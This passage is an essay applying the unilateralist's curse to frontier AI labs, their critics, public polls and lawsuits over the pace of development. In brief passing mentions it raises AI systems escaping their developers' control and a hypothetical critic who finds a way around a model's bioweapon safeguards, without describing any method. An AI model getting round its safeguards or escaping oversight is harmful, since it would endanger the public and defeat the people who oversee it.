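The labs give up very little by making these statements, and could even benefit from them. Fortune pointed out that when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that its models may soon improve themselves also advertises them. A joint slowdown would suit the leading companies by giving newcomers less chance to overtake them.

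Self-interest of this kind doesn't fully explain the statements. A leading company would gain more from freezing the current ranking than one trying to catch up, yet employees of Meta and Thinking Machines signed the July statement, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Anonymous signers got no publicity for it. Self-interest is in any case part of what makes a race, so a company can be greedy and still sincerely want everyone to stop. In the example with two labs, each builds for a private benefit of 1.5, even though both would be better off if neither built.

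Whether the labs support rules that would bind them matters more, and this was the point of Barnett's test. By late 2026 the results were mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly asked for international restraint, and Altman said he had raised the need for it with White House officials. Amodei has gone further. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a federal law that includes mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the labs and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He would let states pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening the companies' liability for harm. All of this would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors.

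On the other hand, Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused tech companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist had called for outside auditors to enforce safety standards. A state law would bind OpenAI's American competitors too, so a company that wanted restraint for everyone should have been less hostile to it, even if it preferred one national standard or feared that state rules would leave its Chinese rivals free.

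The test has therefore supported the race explanation more than Barnett expected, and more strongly for Anthropic than for OpenAI. It mainly supports that explanation for the speed of AI development. Many people at the labs seem to want everyone to go slower, and some would accept a temporary halt if it covered everyone. There is much less evidence that the labs' leaders wish nobody were building advanced AI. Pachocki hopes it will bring new therapies and material abundance, and Amodei thinks the right choices can make its risks very small. They still fit the curse's description of optimists when it comes to whether to build.

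The aftermath of the July break-in is consistent with a mix of the two explanations. Such clear evidence of danger should have made the labs less willing to build if the curse alone explained their behavior, and should have made almost no difference if the race alone did. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that a "warning shot" will not stop a race unless it leads to a change in the payoffs. The evidence changed how carefully OpenAI built for a while, but not its decision to compete.

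### Whether a race excuses entering it

Even a lab that now has no good way to stop may have been wrong to start. In the example with two labs, each is at −0.5 when both are building, and a third lab that stays out suffers two units of harm, so it is at −2. If the third lab joins on the same terms, it gains 1.5 and each lab suffers three units of harm, so all three end up at −1.5. The third lab is better off by 0.5, and the other two are each worse off by 1. Fear of rivals explains why the third lab joined, but its joining made the race more harmful for everybody else.

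Fear of rivals does not remove the curse from a founder's decision to enter the race, because a founder who joins to make it safer is still relying on their own estimate of how much safer they will be than their rivals. When Altman proposed a rival to Google in 2015, he was afraid of Google but also confident in the alternative.

The need to stay in front is also partly a choice. Pachocki recalled that around 2017 OpenAI sought much more computing power than it had planned, because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of artificial general intelligence. Being at the frontier meant keeping up with rivals, but OpenAI had first decided that it ought to be there. It could have tried to influence AI in other ways, as many safety researchers outside the labs did.

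Fear of rivals is a better excuse for staying in the competition than for joining it. Once several labs are closely matched, one that leaves can't undo the competition it helped to start, and its staff and customers may go to a less careful company. A founder who hasn't yet raised any money doesn't face this problem. The decision to enter therefore called for at least as much caution as any the labs have made since. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made it when a mistake would have been much easier to avoid than it is to correct now.

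## Whether to apply the rule to both sides, to neither, or by the stakes

Founders made that early decision with little of the advice that forum users later gave to picketers. People who think this is unfair could stop citing the curse against anyone, or they could ask founders and picketers the same questions. They could also set a higher standard for acts that might do more harm, whoever commits them.

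### Dropping the curse altogether

The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against using the curse as a general reason to hold back. Its author notes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop somebody else. On this view, acting alone does far more good than harm in most fields, and plenty already discourages it: the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. The author argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, and that anyone who wants to prevent a particular act should say what harm it would do.

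The author's examples of people who rightly acted alone include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Galileo is another example, from the 2013 draft of the paper on the curse. In that draft, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the principle of conformity could seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and given up his work on astronomy. They dropped him from the 2016 version, but still thought it unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past.

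"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" includes the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with clearance to read the papers presumably thought that a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

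One of the three answers Bostrom and colleagues give is that acting alone may look better in history than it is, because the successes were more extreme than the failures and are easier to remember, even if the failures were more common. Nobody has counted the successes and failures, so this argument shows only that a list of heroes proves little.

They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom might have wanted him to leak the Pentagon Papers. But those outsiders had not read the documents. Anyone deciding whether to disclose a lab's secrets has the same difficulty, because the public can't have a view on facts it doesn't know.

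Their remaining answer is that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm, because other pressures may already have held people back. Suppose five officials could each leak a document, and fear of punishment has the same effect as lowering each one's estimate of the leak's value by 1.5. If the leak is worth −1, the chance that somebody leaks the document drops from 58% to 3%. If it is worth +1, the chance is still 84%. If all five then raise their thresholds by 1 to allow for the curse, the chance of the good leak falls to 29%, while the chance of the bad one can fall by at most 3 percentage points.

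Lab employees who consider speaking out are in much the same position as these officials, since they may lose their jobs and friends. Builders, by contrast, have money and prestige as incentives to build. So this answer gives people a reason to cite the curse more often against builders than against whistleblowers.

A reader of the LessWrong post added that the officials who kept quiet about Vietnam were involved in what the papers exposed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence of what served the common good. The same doubt applies to lab employees who own shares in the company they might criticise.

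Other readers replied that past dissent is a poor guide to modern technology. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, and history would have gone on much as it did. But some inventions could now end humanity, or end the period in which it is in danger, so holding back could change more than the timing. Another reader pointed out that people in every age could have said this, and that they had feared new metals, gunpowder and even new trade routes without really bad outcomes for humans in general.

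That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to discuss it. Still, the claim that this time is different needs support from the particular technology. That support is easier to find for frontier AI, whose own developers warn of extinction, than for a picket. If irreversibility is the reason to keep invoking the curse, it applies best to the builders.

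The post makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, but its author thinks the curse adds little there, because people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. OpenAI's founders are a counterexample. They knew the dangers, said they were acting for the common good, and went ahead. Dropping the curse for everyone would relieve some critics of an unfair burden, but it would also remove one of the few arguments for restraint that a well-meaning founder might accept.

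### Asking builders and critics the same questions

The table puts four questions to two things that builders do and two that critics do.

| Act | Could one actor do it alone? | Did informed people decline, and why? | Can anyone undo it? | Did anyone ask those affected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding a lab | Yes, with enough money and talent | Some investors did, over the danger, but most possible founders probably never considered it | Partly, since a lab can close but its methods spread | No |
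| Training a much larger model | Yes, if it is one of a handful of companies | OpenAI paused in 2026 for lack of safeguards | Hardly, once rivals know what is possible | No |
| Publishing a warning | Yes | Some insiders keep quiet, perhaps to protect their jobs | The author can correct it but not withdraw it from people's minds | No |
| Picketing an office | Yes, on a small scale | Many did in 2023, and told the organiser why | Mostly | No |

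One actor can do any of these things, and nobody consults everyone affected beforehand. Anyone who objects that picketers never asked the public should object to every lab for the same reason. The lack of consent matters less for a warning, though. As one reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argued, writing has no effect until an audience chooses to read it and pass it on. People can't opt out of the effects of a powerful model.

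The answers differ most on whether informed people declined. Why people declined matters as much as how many did. In Bostrom and colleagues' simple case, an actor whose own estimate is +1 should expect a true value of only +0.5, to allow for error. If the actor then learns that an equally well-informed person considered the step and judged it harmful, the expected value falls to about +0.06, and a second such refusal lowers it to about −0.2. But if someone didn't act because they had never thought of it or were afraid of losing their job, the actor has no reason to change the estimate.

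By this test, the engineer from Portland had the weakest case. He asked people who had thought about protest, and they told him not to go ahead and explained why. A founder in 2015 had much less evidence of this kind, because most of the people able to start a lab had probably never considered whether one would be good for the world. Someone inside a lab who is thinking of publishing a warning can learn little from colleagues' silence, since they may be keeping quiet for reasons of their own.

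Builders now have more evidence about their rivals' judgment. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a company spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. A rival about to train a similar model therefore knows that a well-informed competitor held back over safety. The rival should ask whether its safeguards are better or whether it has just not found the same problems. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit at the time, so its pause is weaker evidence than a free choice would be.

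The same questions can therefore lead to different verdicts without a double standard. The picketer faced the clearest refusals, but his act was also the easiest to undo. A lab that trains a much larger model has fewer refusals to consider but far less chance of correcting a mistake.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, describes two ways a lab could hold back on its own. It could "burn a lead" by using its advantage over rivals to do safety work, though he points out that a lead may not last long if everyone is racing. Or it could drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. One reason he gives for dropping out is that a lab may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them to. This is close to the reasoning behind the principle of conformity.

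### Raising the standard with the stakes

A rule that was stricter when the stakes were higher would allow most pickets, but it would constrain some critics as well as builders. One such critic was *The Progressive*, an American magazine that published how the hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had decided not to reveal it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They accepted that publishing might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb, but thought the benefits were greater.

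These were critics of a dangerous technology who wanted to hold its owners to account, like many critics of AI today. But a mistake could have contributed to a nuclear war, so they needed a far stronger case than someone organising a march against nuclear weapons.

A critic of AI could be in a similar position after finding a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. The public has good reason to know that the safeguards failed. Publishing the method would make the warning more convincing, but it would also help anyone who wanted such a weapon. The critic could give the method privately to the lab and an outside evaluator, and publish only the fact that it worked. If the lab did nothing, the critic would have a stronger case for saying more, but would still need a very strong case to publish instructions that anyone could use.

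Biology has a precedent for checking this kind of disclosure. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may still have helped to lift the curse, provided that journals complied. But an author rejected by one journal can still try another that never joined.

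Carlsmith suggests a stricter check for builders. He thinks that if the failure of a company's safety argument could kill everyone, the argument should be at least as detailed as those regulators demand for nuclear power and commercial flight. Under his proposal, going ahead would be illegal until a neutral third party certified that the company met clear safety standards. AI companies have to do much less now. Both the journals' screening and Carlsmith's certification give the decision to someone other than the person who most wants to go ahead.

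People who judge the stakes for themselves may get them wrong, and whoever most underrates a danger will be the most likely to think that a lenient standard applies. One remedy is to set the standard by how far informed people disagree, which an actor can discover by asking them. The organiser of a picket needs little extra caution if informed estimates range from slightly good publicity to slightly bad. A lab needs a great deal if informed estimates of a training run range from curing most diseases to human extinction, even if its own staff are sure that the run is safe.

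### Who should have a vote

A lab could also defer to a group instead of judging for itself. Bostrom and colleagues consider several groups that could vote, without choosing between them. Limiting the vote to those able to act is practical because they are often easy to identify. But it can tilt the vote in the initiative's favour, as it can among founders who select themselves by their optimism. A vote could instead include everyone competent to evaluate the initiative, or everyone it would affect.

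The moral argument for including everyone affected is that a few actors should not overrule millions of people. But many of those people may know little about the subject, and nobody has a way to hold such a vote on AI, which would have to include most of the world. Children and people not yet born couldn't take part. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that deferring to national laws can create a new unilateralist situation among countries, in which the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the initiative. An American vote would have the same weakness.

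An international body could decide for everybody, but Carlsmith worries that one strong enough to enforce its decisions would concentrate power dangerously. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where a government already has the authority to make competing companies follow the same rules.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Requiring both makes sense, because scientists are better placed to judge how large a risk is, while the people who would bear it have the better claim to decide whether to take it.

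Requiring both scientific consensus and public support also creates two vetoes. Suppose scientists and the public each make one collective judgement, with independent errors of the usual size. Both would approve an initiative worth −1 only about 3% of the time, but they would approve one worth +1 only 71% of the time. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility might readily accept that trade-off, while someone who expects AI to save many lives soon would worry about the good initiatives it blocks. The statement also did not specify how to measure consensus or how much public support would be enough.

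### What the polls asked

Polls are the nearest thing to a vote that anyone has held. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center in late September. It asked about the speed at which AI technology was developing in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the answers as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. (Those who chose "about right" are the ones who would have to explain themselves under the reversal test.)

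An answer of "too fast" does not show what a person fears. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might want slower automation and have no opinion about how a lab should test its largest models.

Question wording also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. The Pew Research Center asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. In its 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm; 55% expected more harm, while 34% expected more good. Positive answers were much more common in the Quinnipiac survey, but negative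 answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

In September, Quinnipiac asked a question closer to the danger that critics of the labs have in mind: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the question does not measure how large they think it is. Someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%.

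Few of these people seem to want AI development to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring. Outside checks have more support. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. That fits Carlsmith's proposal better than it fits a permanent ban.

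Americans may also be more worried than most of the people AI will affect. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. A world vote might therefore go better for the labs than an American one.

A poll can't show whether a particular model will escape from its test environment or whether an alignment method will work. A large majority is good evidence about a technical question only if the voters tend to be right about it. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That falls to about 16% if each voter is right 45% of the time, and adding more voters lowers it further.

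People's errors are not independent either. A reader of the LessWrong post imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the guru's opinion, while agreement among people who normally disagree would be much stronger evidence. Many Americans have presumably formed their views of AI from the same news stories and executives' warnings, so the 64% did not all reach their views independently. But the poll is good evidence that the public has not consented to the current pace. A lab that claims to act for everyone's benefit should take that into account, even if it thinks the public overestimates the danger.

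### Agreement among the builders

A vote among builders on the pace of development might now have the same result as a vote among the public. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were still obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

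An agreement between rivals may be easier to keep than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Getting there first lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the other country is rushing, but rushing raises it by 40 points if the other is holding back. So each country may prefer to wait as long as it expects the other to wait, which is known as a stag hunt. Carlsmith warns that this fails if one country does not believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the other does. That country would be the optimist in the unilateralist's curse.

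Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in two states have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, arguing that the companies broke competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", a phrase from the staff petition of July. If the lawsuit succeeds, companies could be liable for trying to decide as a group, even though the principle of conformity recommends it. A government could avoid this problem by setting the limits itself.

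### Asking a court to decide

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that they wanted a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the request more narrowly, as covering more capable systems and AI that independently conducts or directs research into them.

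According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits argue that California's law against unfair business practices already forbids recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. No court had ruled on these claims when the article appeared the next day.

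Much of their evidence comes from the builders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk. It also cites a document filed that week for Anthropic's sale of shares, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such dangers to investors, though they have a legal reason to mention even unlikely ones. The warnings show that the builders took the risk seriously, but they can't show how large it is.

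Bringing a lawsuit is closer to deferring to an institution than to acting unilaterally. The four organisations that brought this case did so without asking everyone it might affect, and most Americans apparently don't want AI development to stop. But unlike a lab that trains a model, the plaintiffs cannot get what they want by acting alone. They have to persuade a judge, the companies can respond, and whoever loses can appeal.

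The danger of blocking alone returns if many courts can each stop the same company. Florida's request was still pending in November, and eight other states had sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that those states want, among other things, to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If ten courts each judged a project worth +1 with the usual independent errors, at least one would block it 82% of the time. The true figure would be lower because courts apply laws and follow one another's reasoning. An order against OpenAI alone would also leave its rivals free to continue. Responding to Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted policies that covered the whole industry.
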